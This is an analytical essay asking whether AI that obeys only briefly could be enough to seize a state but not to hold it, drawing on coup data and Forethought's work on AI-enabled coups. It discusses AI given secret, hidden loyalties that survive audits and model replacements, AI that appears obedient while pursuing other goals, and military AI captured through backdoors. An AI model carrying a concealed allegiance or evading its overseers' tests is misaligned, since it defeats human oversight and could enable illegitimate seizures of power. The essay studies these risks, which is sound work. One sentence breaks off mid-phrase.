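# Seizing power and holding it as different tests of AI obedience

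## The question and the ideas behind it

An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power in which AI systems do work that would otherwise need many cooperating people, such as holding the roads into the capital, taking over the broadcaster and keeping the ministries open the next morning. Nobody has carried one out. The idea combines an old subject in political science, the coup d'état, with a newer worry that machines able to do the work of soldiers and officials might do it for whoever controls them. A ruler who had such machines would no longer depend on people who can refuse.

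Suppose a dozen people seize a capital using AI systems that follow their orders for two weeks. They close the parliament, arrest the cabinet and face down the few army units that resist. Three years later, someone or something still has to watch the generals, pay the police, sift the informers' reports and guard the new ruler's residence at night. If AI systems do that work too, they will have had to obey for three years without a break, through software updates, foreign intelligence services' attempts to break in and efforts by the ruler's own allies to get around them. Could AI that a ruler can trust only for short periods be enough to seize a state but not to keep it?

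Seizing power here means illegitimately taking control of a state. The seizure lasts from the first overt move until organised resistance at the centre ends. Holding power means keeping that control afterwards against subjects, foreign states and insiders, including through a change of ruler. Insiders are the officers, officials and allies whose cooperation a ruler needs and who could remove him.

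### Why rulers have needed other people

Even the most absolute rulers have depended on other people. In *The Dictator's Handbook*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2011) use the term "winning coalition" for the people a leader must keep happy to stay in power. They estimate that an American president needs about 35 million voters, while Kim Jong-il, who then ruled North Korea, needed seven or eight people. Their first rule for staying in power is to depend on as few people as possible, but every ruler needs some coalition and has to pay it. By their account, Robert Mugabe ruined Zimbabwe's economy but kept paying senior officers through cholera, drought and famine.

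The political theorist Hannah Arendt had already asked what would happen if machines replaced soldiers. In *Reflections on Violence*, Arendt (1969) included a forecast that robot soldiers would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years" among the things that had upset old certainties about war. Armies still consist mostly of people, but her political point did not depend on the date. In a passage of "On Violence" that opens the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), she wrote that no government had ever rested on violence alone, since even a totalitarian ruler needs a secret police and its informers. She thought only robot soldiers could change this, because they might let one man destroy whomever he pleased at the push of a button.

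Roger Berkowitz, whose commentary accompanies the passage, adds that no tyrant is fully on his own, because somebody has to build, program and maintain the machines. He thinks this is only a weak protection, because a programmer or an electrician can justify a day's work far more easily than a secret policeman can justify an arrest or a killing. In terms of the winning coalition, a ruler with robot soldiers has to satisfy whoever can retrain them or switch them off.

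### Three ways AI could make a coup easier

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, published in April 2025 by Forethought, a research organisation studying the consequences of advanced AI, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar name three risk factors. They consider AI that can do nearly all human work, including physical work, so programmers and electricians could be replaced too.

Singular loyalty means that the AI workforce that replaces soldiers and civil servants answers to a single leader. For example, an army might buy combat robots that their makers trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no rule for when the two conflict, and the robots might then carry out an illegal order. Secret loyalty means that AI serves a master its users don't know about. A company chief might have his AI researchers plant a hidden allegiance in the next model, which ends up in the army's drones.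 Exclusive access means that a few people keep certain capabilities to themselves. A president who alone controls the best hacking systems might use them to take over robots that his own army has deployed.

These factors make different demands on the AI's obedience. A president who uses an exclusive hacking system for one night needs it to work for him only that night. The company chief needs much more, because the AI's hidden loyalty to him has to survive testing, procurement and possibly several generations of models before anyone moves on the capital.

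The authors also argue that, after a coup, its leader could replace even his closest allies with AI and so gain an unprecedentedly stable grip on power, perhaps indefinitely. This would require the AI to stay loyal. Forethought contrasts human staff, whose allegiance a leader must earn and maintain, with an AI workforce that somebody could make "unwaveringly loyal". There is a serious technical case that AI could be made this obedient, based on restoring earlier versions and having AI systems check one another. The authors also allow that a coup might succeed only temporarily if the AI merely appeared obedient while pursuing other goals.

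All of this assumes AI far beyond the systems of April 2025, able to surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and cyber offence. Progress since then has been fast but uneven. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude from the latest results of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. But when METR's staff scored evaluations that AI models had designed, they judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on work inside OpenAI and Google that AI completes much shorter tasks there than the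 benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is widening. Strategy and administration depend on judgement, and the judgement of AI in late 2026 is still well short of the level assumed here.

Less advanced AI can matter too, and perhaps more for holding power than for seizing it. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems that enable authoritarian practices in different kinds of regime. Their recurring features include overreliance on automation, the pooling of mass data and gaps in oversight, none of which requires highly accurate or advanced AI. A ruler could therefore delegate some surveillance and repression to fairly crude systems long before any AI could seize a capital for him.

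### What counts as obedience

An AI system is obedient if it does what its principal intends, even when others resist the principal's orders. The principal is the person, office or rule that the system's builders made it to obey. Plenty of software does what its owner wants when nobody objects, but a usurper needs a system that obeys him while judges declare his orders void, crowds stand in front of the vehicles and rivals try to give orders of their own.

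The rivals may succeed in capturing military AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists several ways this could happen: political subversion, backdoors, instructions that insiders secretly insert, and cyber-warfare. Unlike a bombing raid, a cyber-attack can leave the attacker in command of the forces he has struck. An AI system that follows its captor's orders exactly is still disobedient, because the captor is not its principal.

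Obedience is different from competence. A less capable system may try to hold a bridge as ordered and lose it, while a highly capable one may refuse to go there. METR's best-known measure, the length of tasks AI can complete, expressed as the time they take people, tracks competence. It doesn't show a would-be ruler whose orders a model would follow in a crisis. On the night of the coup, he may not care why he lost the bridge, but the reason matters afterwards, when he has to choose between a more capable model and a more loyal one.

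Obedience also differs from alignment with the public good. One of Forethought's main recommendations is that developers train AI to follow the law and refuse to take part in coups. Such a system would fail a usurper completely because it was obeying its own principal, the law. The usurper would see this refusal as a defect, but it would protect everyone else. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that human control over nuclear weapons was necessary to avoid a worldwide nuclear war, that avoiding one sometimes took disobedience, and that it is an open question whether military AI could permit such disobedience.

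Commenters on *AI-enabled coups*, the post that announced the report, disagreed about how to build the safeguard. One proposed that developers instil a sense of proper purpose in a model throughout its training, so that a plotter could never get hold of a merely compliant version. Another preferred AI that follows its operators' intentions, because humans can still correct it, whereas values that turn out badly might be permanent. The correctable kind is more useful to a usurper, but whoever takes it from him can correct it too.

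### A copy, a model and a line of models

People who speak of "the AI" staying loyal may mean a running copy, a model, or a line of models. A running copy is a single instance with its own orders and its own record of what has happened so far. A model is the trained system from which an operator can start any number of identical copies. A line of models is a series in which each model replaces the one before it and may do much of the work of building the next.

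Obedience can fail separately in a single copy, in a model, or across a line of successive models. A copy that has spent six weeks running a province's police may start to misread its orders while the model it came from is unchanged. The operator can stop that copy and start a fresh one. If the fault lies in the model, every copy has it, including any fresh one. Forethought estimates that AI companies could run millions or billions of copies by 2030 if the systems match the human brain's efficiency, so one such fault could affect an entire army. A line of models may also change masters even though each model serves faithfully for as long as it is in use, because somebody tampered with the loyalty at a hand-over or because the training failed to reproduce it.

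In the paper's longest scenario, the fictional Dr. Nathan Reeves, head of an American government AI project, orders his AI workforce to build loyalty to himself into all future systems. Each generation passes this loyalty to the next without error, until the army's drones, tanks and communications are secretly under his control. The scenario illustrates well how the risk factors combine, but it also assumes the hardest kind of obedience, which must survive every replacement of the system that obeys.

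### The claim, premise by premise

The list below breaks down the claim that short-lived obedience is enough to seize power but not to keep it, and gives the section that tests each part.

- Premise 1: Seizing power is short. ("How long a seizure of power takes")
- Premise 2: Holding power is long. ("What holding power for years requires")
- Premise 3: The obedience of AI systems decays with time. ("What is known about AI obedience over long periods" and, for the contrary case, "Whether resets and mutual checks can keep AI obedient for decades")
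- Premise 4, which draws on the other three: Therefore short-lived obedience suffices only for seizing power. ("The arithmetic of obedience over days and over decades")

The argument is tidy but open to attack at several points. Premise 1 depends on when the seizure is taken to begin. If it begins with the first overt move, it may well be short, but by then the company chief with the hidden allegiance has relied on his systems for months or years.

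Premise 3 has two readings. Use or retraining may make AI systems less obedient in the third year than in the first week. Or the systems may stay the same but have a small chance of failing each day, so that a failure eventually happens. The second reading requires much less evidence and may be enough for the argument.

It is also unclear whether an AI's obedience wears away with calendar time or with the amount of work it does. Forethought calculates that an AI system that thinks ten times as fast as a person, and never sleeps, would do thirty days' worth of human thinking in a day. At that rate, a two-week coup would contain 420 days of thought. If the amount of work is what matters, seizing power is already a long test of obedience.

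How much could a successful fortnight tell the new ruler about year three? One participant in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* thought it would tell him a good deal: the AI systems had taken a country and handed the power straight back to the person who gave the order, so alignment seemed to be working. Another was unpersuaded, since misaligned AI that had found a human leader useful during the coup might go on finding him useful for some time after it. The second reply seems to me the stronger for a ruler's purposes, because

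## How long a seizure of power takes

Most coups that historians can time lasted hours or days, so the premise that seizing power is quick holds up well for military takeovers. It is weaker for elected leaders who dismantle the limits on their own power, and for plots that begin inside an AI company long before anyone openly moves against the government.

### What the counts of coups can tell

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. They merged fourteen earlier datasets into a list of 2,141 possible coups and checked the doubtful ones against news archives. They excluded rebel offensives, mass protests, foreign invasions and plots that never led to visible action. They ended with 457 attempts, of which 227 succeeded and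 230 failed.

Other researchers define coups differently but also find that plotters who act openly succeed about half the time. Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) covers 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 472 successful coups and 408 unsuccessful attempts from 1945 to early 2026, a success rate of 54 per cent.

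Powell and Thyne call a coup successful if its perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. They took this rule from earlier researchers and admit that it is somewhat arbitrary, but they prefer it to asking whether the plotters got what they wanted, which outsiders can rarely establish. The rule helps little in measuring how long a seizure takes, because plotters who win in three hours and plotters who need six days get the same code. A coup also counts as a success after a week even if it starts fighting that goes on for years. Powell and Thyne suggest that the coups in Nepal in 1960 and Afghanistan in 1978 sparked civil conflicts.

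The two still update their data. On 29 August 2026 Powell added an attempt in Niger, promised to code its outcome within a week and warned that substantial revisions to the whole dataset would follow. Janes' *Attempted coup in Niger very likely expands division between army and government* (2026) reports that soldiers attacked key sites in the capital on 28 and 29 August. PRS Group's *Niger Coup Attempt & ICRG Risk Metrics* (2026), published by a firm that sells risk ratings, says loyalist troops regained control and detained dozens of mutineers. The title of the Egmont Institute's *Moody Mutiny or Coup Attempt in Niger?* (2026) suggests it is debatable whether this was a coup attempt. If it was, it seems to have been decided in little more than a night.

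None of these counts gives a distribution of durations, so the evidence must come from single cases. The historian Danny Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, describes two he has studied closely. The German officers who tried to kill Hitler and overthrow his regime on 20 July 1944 were losing their supporters by late afternoon. The young Japanese officers who occupied much of central Tokyo in February 1936 lasted four days.

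Both attempts failed, and failed coups are easier to time because they end with arrests, while successful ones gradually turn into governments. Successful coups may be faster still. Singh told an interviewer, in On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, that the stronger the coup makers are, the more quick, orderly and bloodless the coup will be. He was generalising from his research rather than reporting a measurement, but the pattern fits his account of how coups work.

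### Why soldiers settle the matter quickly

Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* quotes his definition of such a game as a situation where each person "has an incentive to do what others are doing" and so acts on beliefs about what the others will do. He rejects two common explanations of who wins. Some writers treat a coup as a battle, which the stronger or more skilful side wins, and others treat it as a kind of election, in which officers choose the side they agree with.

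Suppose that a hundred commanders will each join whichever side they expect most of the others to join. If they all expect forty-five to join the plotters, none of them does, and the government survives. If news raises that expectation to fifty-five, all hundred join the plotters. This small shift in expectations moves the whole army from one stable state to another, without any change in the commanders' opinions of the government or in the number of tanks each side had beforehand.

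Tom Davidson of Forethought explains in episode 46 of the AXRP podcast why the old state looks solid until it breaks. Soldiers may hate the regime and still enforce its laws because each expects the others to do so. After a seizure of power, the same expectation can keep the new regime in place, even if most of the army would have preferred the old one.

On this account, a coup is decided quickly for three reasons. First, waiting is dangerous. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* says that people on the ground can hardly tell whether a coup is succeeding, and that choosing the wrong side is "supremely dangerous". Second, each commander who publicly takes a side makes the next one's choice easier. Third, neither side wants a long fight, since both hope to govern the country afterwards with the army intact. Once a side expects to lose, its members usually surrender or flee.

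Singh's best evidence comes from Ghana, where he interviewed officers who had fought on both sides of several coups. Most told him that their politics had little to do with which side they chose. They had thought about their own interests and their responsibility for their soldiers, and picked the side more likely to win.

Orbach accepts the general idea but thinks Singh pushed it too far. He objects that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana and that starting the sample in 1950 leaves out the coups of interwar Europe, China and Japan. He also thinks ideology limits what soldiers will believe. In 1944 the plotters' claim that the whole army was with them lost credibility once everyone knew Hitler was alive. In Tokyo in 1936 some undecided officers seemed ready to join the rebels until the emperor, whom the rebels themselves regarded as divine, ordered the army to put down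 the revolt.

These are serious objections to Singh's account of who wins, but they weaken the claim that coups are short less. The Japanese case even shows what can prolong one. Orbach thinks the emperor's intervention ensured that the plotters would fail, and that the army then took three days to defeat them only because its generals wanted to avoid a violent showdown in central Tokyo.

### Moscow, August 1991

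Singh's only detailed case from outside Ghana is the attempt to remove Mikhail Gorbachev, the last leader of the Soviet Union. In August 1991 a group of senior officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, declared a state of emergency and kept Gorbachev from governing. He was back in power three days later. Powell and Thyne use this case to show why researchers need a minimum duration for counting a coup as successful, since the plotters did depose him but nobody would say they had won.

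As Orbach retells Singh's chapter, the junta had much more power than the loyalists around Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, who had made its parliament building in Moscow his headquarters. Yeltsin could not have won a battle, so his side tried to change what everyone believed about the balance of support. It put out a stream of misinformation claiming that the plotters were decrepit, elderly generals whom nobody supported, and that officers and soldiers were leaving them in great numbers.

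The public, the army and the politicians came to believe this, and in the end so did the plotters. They commanded one of the largest armies in the world but did not trust it to obey them for even one night. They were almost certain that their troops would not obey an order to attack the parliament, so they called the attack off at the last moment, and the coup crumbled shortly afterwards. On this reading, the expectation of disobedience stopped the attack, rather than disobedience itself.

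Orbach also uses the Moscow case to correct Singh on the media. Neither side could silence the other, and Orbach thinks this will be normal in modern countries. In Turkey's attempted coup of 2016, the plotters occupied a major television station, but President Erdoğan reached the nation through an aide's phone, and angry crowds surrounded the tanks. If both sides can always make their case, beliefs may take longer to settle than when a single broadcaster served the whole country. That could lengthen coups somewhat, though the Turkish attempt also collapsed quickly.

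### When AI systems replace the soldiers

A junta whose forces were all AI systems would not need to win over any commanders. Forethought thinks that full automation could let one person carry out a coup without any other human's support. If one faction controlled all the AI systems, the seizure could be even shorter than the historical cases, because nobody would need time to decide whether to join.

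The machines might, however, answer to different people. Forethought recommends that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup, so a careful state would divide control on purpose. Coups end quickly mainly because human soldiers change sides when they expect to lose and hesitate to kill members of their own army. Robots built to obey a particular commander would do neither. The struggle would then be more like a battle, which Singh says a coup is not, and it could go on until one side ran out of machines. The length of past coups may therefore be a poor guide to how long a contest between obedient machines would last.

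Davidson also suggests in the interview that a plotter might need the loyalty of only a tenth of the automated force, if the rest were designed to do nothing during a constitutional crisis. Doing nothing would favour whoever moved first, even though it sounds like a safe default for a weapon. Human soldiers who wait to see who is winning have the same effect.

AI also makes a lapse in obedience more dangerous for the plotter. A coup that relies on people can survive a good deal of disobedience, because different units refuse for different reasons and a leader who loses one battalion may still have others. Copies of one AI model share its faults, so if one copy refuses an order to arrest a judge, the rest will probably refuse it too, at about the same moment. The plotter might be able to correct the fault in a few weeks, but he has only a few hours. Ministers, police chiefs and the officers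 of any human units would see that he does not control his own forces and would start to side with his opponents. Yeltsin had to persuade people that the plotters' troops were deserting, but if AI forces refused orders in public, people would not need persuading.

A ruler in his third year is usually better placed to survive an AI failure than someone still seizing power. He has prisons, money, a police force and some people who depend on him, and he may have time to replace the system that failed. A short seizure therefore requires AI to obey only briefly, but to be very reliable at the first real order. Months of faithful routine work are weak evidence of that reliability, because nobody was resisting the AI's orders during those months. "The arithmetic of obedience over days and over decades" works through how a very risky first day changes the comparison.

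Forethought thinks that advanced AI could do a month's or even a year's worth of thinking in a day. If AI systems become less obedient the more they do, even a three-day coup could therefore be a substantial test of their obedience.

### Takeovers that last for years

Powell and Thyne's count leaves out 52 self-coups, or *autogolpes*, in which leaders seize extra power for themselves, because nobody is trying to unseat the leader. Some self-coups are quick. In 1962 Khaled el-Azm became Syria's premier through a vote of confidence, dissolved parliament soon afterwards and began to rule by decree. In others, the leader gradually removes the checks on his power while elections continue and the courts stay open, so it is hard to say when the old order ended.

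Davidson considers Venezuela the best example of such a takeover from start to finish. Its history also includes two ordinary coups. In February 1992 Hugo Chávez, then an army officer, led a coup that failed within a day, and he went to prison. He was elected president in December 1998, and a new constitution strengthened his office in 1999. In April 2002 officers removed him, but he was back in about two days. In 2004 his majority in the legislature enlarged the supreme court from 20 judges to 32, which let it appoint his supporters. Chávez died in 2013 and Nicolás Maduro succeeded him. In 2017 the supreme court briefly claimed the powers of the legislature, which the opposition had won. By 2020, Davidson says, most observers regarded the country as authoritarian.

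The attempts of 1992 and 2002 both failed within days. The takeover that worked took between five and twenty years, depending on which step counts as decisive, and it outlived the man who started it. It is also hard to say when a gradual takeover begins, because each step can look like ordinary politics and the leader holds power lawfully for much of the takeover.

Slow takeovers may also be the more likely danger in the countries that build the most advanced AI. Davidson points out that mature democracies have been very resistant to military coups but noticeably less resistant to gradual takeovers, and he mentions Hungary as a recent example of a government that has removed checks on itself step by step. If he is right, the historical evidence for short seizures comes mostly from military coups, which a rich democracy has least reason to expect.

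AI might speed up a gradual takeover. Today, the need for human helpers is one thing that slows a leader down. Davidson argues that he has to offer them an ideology and plausible reasons for each step, and some will balk at the worst things he asks for. AI officials that simply followed instructions would remove much of this delay. But a takeover that now takes fifteen years would still take more than seven if AI halved its length, and the leader would depend on AI systems throughout for work such as watching opponents, drafting decrees and choosing whom to prosecute.

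The leader can manage this long dependence because a gradual takeover consists of many small tasks, few of them urgent, with time to recover between them. If an AI system refuses to draft an unlawful decree in March, he is still president in April and can change the supplier, retrain the system, or give the job to a lawyer. He can also check the systems' work, because they serve him openly.

### The months before the first overt move

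The coup datasets also miss what happens before anyone acts. Powell and Thyne rejected 167 events because nobody had openly challenged the leader. One was an alleged plot in Haiti in October 2000, which ended with the arrest of eight senior police officers. They had good reasons for leaving plots out, since the press often misses them and governments sometimes invent them to justify repression. The Cline Center's list does include 281 conspiracies. If all of these were real and count as failures, the share of successes falls from 54 to 41 per cent. Neither figure covers undiscovered plots.

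Ordinary plotters have to keep their preparations secret among a few people for weeks or months. A company chief who plants a hidden loyalty in his own AI has to keep it hidden until it has reached the army's robots. Forethought argues that the best time to catch him may be long before any army is involved, because by the time an army is buying new systems, the company's AI could be helping them pass their tests.

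During this period the hidden loyalty can fail in two ways. It can be discovered, which ends the plot and probably the plotter's career. It can also fade unnoticed, because later training weakened it or one generation of AI did not pass it on properly, and then the plotter learns of the failure only when he gives the order. He cannot easily find out sooner, since every check on a secret loyalty risks exposing it. A general who doubts a colonel can sound him out over dinner and offer him money or a promotion if he is wavering. The company chief can have his AI workers test the new systems while they are still in his laboratories, but checking on them is much harder once the army has them.

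In 2025 Forethought judged that inserting a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing would be very difficult, and that the deception researchers had managed to train into models was basic and easy to discover. It expects advanced AI to make concealment much easier, though detection may improve as well. A loyalty planted this year would also have to go undetected by any tests invented by the time the army buys its robots.

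A hidden loyalty may still be easier to preserve than the length of the wait suggests. It is inactive on most days, and the risk of exposing or losing it comes from particular events, such as an audit, a round of retraining or the replacement of one model by the next. The number of these events therefore probably matters more than the number of months. A secret loyalty might be more likely to last ten years in an army that kept the same model than in one that changed models every year.

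Secretly building a private force would have a similar weakness. Forethought imagines a company whose AI does more military research in a few months than the rest of the world does in a decade, and whose robots then manufacture the weapons. Building an army in months would be fast, but the AI would have to keep it secret from regulators, customers and suppliers the whole time.

### Which seizures are a short test

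The premise holds when a plotter needs the AI to obey contested orders only once the overt move begins. This is true of a president with an exclusive hacking system. It is also true of a head of state whose military robots already follow his orders openly, because before the coup he gives them only orders that nobody contests. For both, the test lasts hours or days, and there is little chance to fix a failure. AI that its owner could trust only for short periods might be enough, if those periods included the first night of the coup.

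A secretly loyal AI has to stay obedient for a long time, even if the coup itself takes an afternoon. It has to remain loyal through every audit and replacement, while its master can do little to check or renew that loyalty without exposing himself. An AI that stays obedient only for short periods would probably fail him before he was ready to act.

A gradual takeover can last as long as many dictatorships, but a leader who can openly check and replace his AI systems may get through it with AI that he trusts for only a few weeks at a time. How long AI must stay obedient during a seizure therefore depends on how often the plotter can renew its obedience as well as on how long the seizure lasts. An established ruler can also check and replace his systems openly, so the length of his rule alone doesn't show that short-lived obedience is too little for holding power.

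## What holding power for years requires

Muammar al-Qaddafi took over Libya in 1969 with a few allies and 48 rounds of ammunition, according to Majalla's *Paths to Power*, a review of a book on dictatorships by the political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz. He then ruled for 42 years. *Paths to Power* also reports that officers who seize power often have no detailed plans for using it.

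Those 42 years would not necessarily be one long test for an AI system. Ruling a country involves at least five tasks: managing insiders, repressing subjects, administering and taxing, staying informed, and resisting foreign states. A ruler might give some of this work to AI systems that he restarts every morning, while other parts might need unbroken loyalty. The consequences of a single lapse in obedience also vary by task, from a problem he can fix the next day to the loss of his power.

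### Who removes dictators

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik traces the politics of dictatorship to two conflicts, which he calls the problems of authoritarian control and authoritarian power-sharing. The first is between the ruler and the majority he excludes from power, and the second is between the ruler and the allies he needs to govern. Dictatorship makes both conflicts worse because no independent authority can enforce an agreement between a dictator and his allies, and either side can always turn to violence. If a ruler promises a general the interior ministry and then gives it to a cousin, the general has no court to go to, and his only protection is the threat to help replace the ruler.

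Svolik counted 316 dictators who lost power by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and could establish how 303 of them fell. Regime insiders removed 205 of the 303, more than two-thirds. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. On these figures, a usurper has far more to fear from regime insiders than from the public.

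The size of the gap depends on who counts as an insider. Svolik includes anyone from the dictator's inner circle, government or security forces, so his count covers both the party colleagues who replaced Khrushchev in 1964 and officers who seize power by force. *The Rise Predicts the Fall* (Sudduth and Bell 2018) follows 773 non-democratic leaders who took office between 1950 and 2016, of whom 270 lost power against their will. Sudduth and Bell attribute 102 of these falls to coalition collapse, meaning a reshuffle or a legal removal that left the regime in place. Another 66 leaders fell to coups that overthrew the regime, which Sudduth and Bell treat as the work of outsiders. Insiders therefore account for 38 per cent of the 270 falls if those coups are attributed to outsiders, and 62 per cent if they are attributed to insiders.

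Svolik's count also stops before the Arab uprisings of 2011. Lawfare's *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, with data to 2012, also finds that revolts topple autocrats less often than insiders do, but treats revolt as a growing danger. A ruler cannot simply guard against the likelier threat and ignore the other. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, argue that leaders liberalise when the masses are the greater threat and tighten their rule when elites are. A ruler who tightens control to restrain the generals therefore withholds concessions that might calm the public.

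### How long a new ruler lasts

Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, list 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. They define a regime by the rules that decide which group its leaders come from, so a junta that replaces its chairman with another member is still the same regime. In military dictatorships, the leader's chance of losing office was between 16 and 20 per cent a year, depending on the data, and the regime's chance of ending was about 13 per cent. A monarch's chance of losing office was about 5 per cent a year. Across all autocracies, the average time to a leader's ouster was about seven years, half the average life of a regime.

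If a yearly risk of 16 to 20 per cent stayed constant, between one in nine and one in six military rulers would last a decade. This is only a rough guide to how long rulers last after a coup, because Geddes and colleagues classify rulers by the kind of regime they lead, not by how they came to power. Their military category also excludes strongmen whom fellow officers cannot restrain, and a usurper with his own machines would probably be such a strongman.

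Sudduth and Bell compare leaders who forcibly replaced a whole regime, by rebellion, mass protest or a regime-changing coup, with those who took power through an irregular reshuffle that left the regime standing. They estimate that the first group were three to five times less likely to lose power by force. Dictators all claim to be strong, so rivals discount parades and sham elections. But a leader who has just overthrown a government has shown that enough people will take risks for him, and this deters would-be challengers.

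This protection works against rebels, protesters and officers who want to overturn the regime, since they would have to beat the leader's supporters in the open. Sudduth and Bell find that in a leader's first years it does nothing against assassins, foreign powers or his own allies, and that even against rebels and the other outside challengers it disappears after eight or nine years. Over time, the leader's original supporters drift away or he purges them, and the memory of his victory fades.

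An AI-enabled usurper would also have shown his strength, but he would have shown only that his machines obeyed him that week. Rivals would be deterred only while they believed the machines still obeyed him. Soldiers who fought for a man in January may feel some attachment to him in December, but by then an AI system may have been retrained or replaced, and its successor has never had to obey a contested order. His show of strength might therefore wear off in a year or two instead of eight or nine, unless he found some way to repeat it.

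### Two coups in Burkina Faso

Burkina Faso had two successful coups in 2022. On 24 January, a day after mutinies began in several barracks, soldiers led by Lieutenant-Colonel Paul-Henri Sandaogo Damiba deposed President Roch Kaboré. The army was angry about its losses to jihadist insurgents, who had killed around fifty gendarmes in one attack the previous November, and Damiba promised to restore security. On 30 September Captain Ibrahim Traoré and other junior officers removed Damiba, saying he too had failed against the insurgents. Days earlier, insurgents had ambushed a supply convoy in the north. Damiba resigned two days after the coup and left for Togo.

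By Powell and Thyne's seven-day rule, both Damiba's and Traoré's coups succeeded. Damiba held power for about eight months before part of his own army, rather than his subjects or a foreign state, overthrew him. The strength he had shown in January did not protect him from men on his own side. In Sudduth and Bell's terms, Traoré's coup looks like a reshuffle, since he kept the junta's name and much of its programme.

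The case also shows how failure at one task can lead to failure at another. Damiba's failure against the insurgents was one of defence and administration, which need not bring a ruler down quickly by itself. It brought him down because it gave his officers a grievance and a justification for removing him. AI soldiers might have helped him either by fighting the insurgents better or by guarding him against Traoré. To guard him, they would have needed to obey for one or two days at the end of September, against men in the same uniform who had been his comrades, and he could not have known in advance which days those would be.

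### Guarding a ruler from his allies

Svolik distinguishes contested autocrats, whose allies can still credibly threaten to remove them, from established autocrats, who are so powerful that their allies no longer can. Few dictators become established. Stalin began as the first among equals and became invincible only after a series of confrontations in which his colleagues might have stopped him. Established autocrats generally lose power for reasons other than a revolt by their allies. An invasion removed Saddam Hussein, and Stalin died of a stroke. A usurper who replaced his allies with AI, as Forethought imagines, might become established within months, though he would still depend on whoever maintained the machines.

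Guarding a ruler against insiders is continuous work, but one copy of an AI system can watch the residence tonight and a fresh copy can take over tomorrow. If tonight's copy misreads an order while everyone is asleep, the mistake does no harm and perhaps nobody notices. The same mistake during a coup could get the ruler killed before anyone could correct it.

Holding power for years is harder than a long series of separate nights for two reasons. First, an insider can wait for a lapse or cause one, so lapses and attacks will not coincide merely by chance. He may have chosen the security software, or know which orders confuse it. Second, somebody has to start each new copy and tell it whom to obey, and that person is an insider unless the ruler does it himself or leaves it to another AI system. The copies can be short-lived, but the arrangement that decides whose orders they accept has to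 stay intact for as long as he rules. "What rulers would do as AI obedience decays" covers what a ruler might do to protect it, as part of coup-proofing.

### Ministries, taxes and foreign armies

Of the five tasks, administration leaves the most room for error. Officials assess taxes once a year and pay salaries once a month, and they can correct most mistakes in the next round. If an AI system underpays the police in May, the ruler can pay them the difference in June, as long as he learns of the mistake before they stop working. AI that he trusted only for short periods could do much of this work, as in a gradual takeover.

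Bad administration does its damage slowly. Sudduth and Bell find that faster economic growth is associated with a lower risk of losing power to rebellion, protest or a regime-changing coup, but find no clear effect on removal by insiders. A tax system that takes too much from farmers for five years could therefore bring down a ruler without any dramatic failure, though five years is also ample time to notice and repair the fault.

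Foreign states rarely remove dictators. Sudduth and Bell count 24 cases since 1950, including the American removal of Mossadegh in Iran in 1953 and the Soviet removal of Nagy in Hungary in 1956. The intervening states were usually so much stronger that the leader's support at home made little difference. Perfectly obedient AI would not have saved such leaders unless it had also made their armies much more powerful.

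An invasion is a short, intense test, much like a coup, but foreign intelligence services work all the time. They can spend years studying the AI models a regime relies on, and they need to find a way in only once. A ruler can survive a theft of documents or a few days of jammed communications, but he probably could not survive a foreign service taking command of his armed machines, and by the time he found out, he might have nothing left to retake them with. Resisting foreign states therefore comes closest to a continuous test of obedience, though little happens on most days.

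### When the army stops shooting

Repression consists mostly of small jobs, such as following a journalist, breaking up a meeting or searching a flat. If an AI system fails to arrest someone, it or its replacement can usually try again the next day. Occasionally the job is to disperse a crowd large enough to bring down the government, and if the system refuses, the government may fall before anyone can try again.

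In December 1989, riots broke out in the Romanian town of Timişoara after years of severe shortages. The dictator, Nicolae Ceauşescu, called a rally in Bucharest to condemn the riots. According to Svolik, the crowd of roughly 100,000 turned on him, so he promised higher salaries. When that failed, he ordered the security forces to clear the square. Protests spread across the country, and the army refused to keep using force. Within three days he was under arrest, and after a summary trial soldiers shot him and his wife.

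Svolik uses Ceauşescu's fall as the model of a popular uprising, but the crowd won because the army stopped obeying. Machines that kept firing might have saved him that week. This is the strongest case for thinking that obedient AI would change how dictatorships end, but it concerns only a few days of his 24 years in power.

It is less clear that machines could have kept the crowd from forming. Ceauşescu called the rally himself, apparently expecting support, and misjudged the crowd's mood despite having an effective secret police.

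### Ten dissidents in a million people

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that AI will not end this kind of ignorance. A system that predicts threats gives each person, message or movement a probability of being dangerous, and somebody has to choose how high that probability must be before the police act. Lowering the threshold catches more real opponents but also more innocent people, and raising it catches fewer of both. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

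Arresting innocent people and missing real opponents both hurt the ruler. Wrongful arrests create grievances, swamp the security services with useless leads, and show people that compliance does not keep them safe. Missed opponents organise in places the model does not monitor while the ruler believes he is secure.

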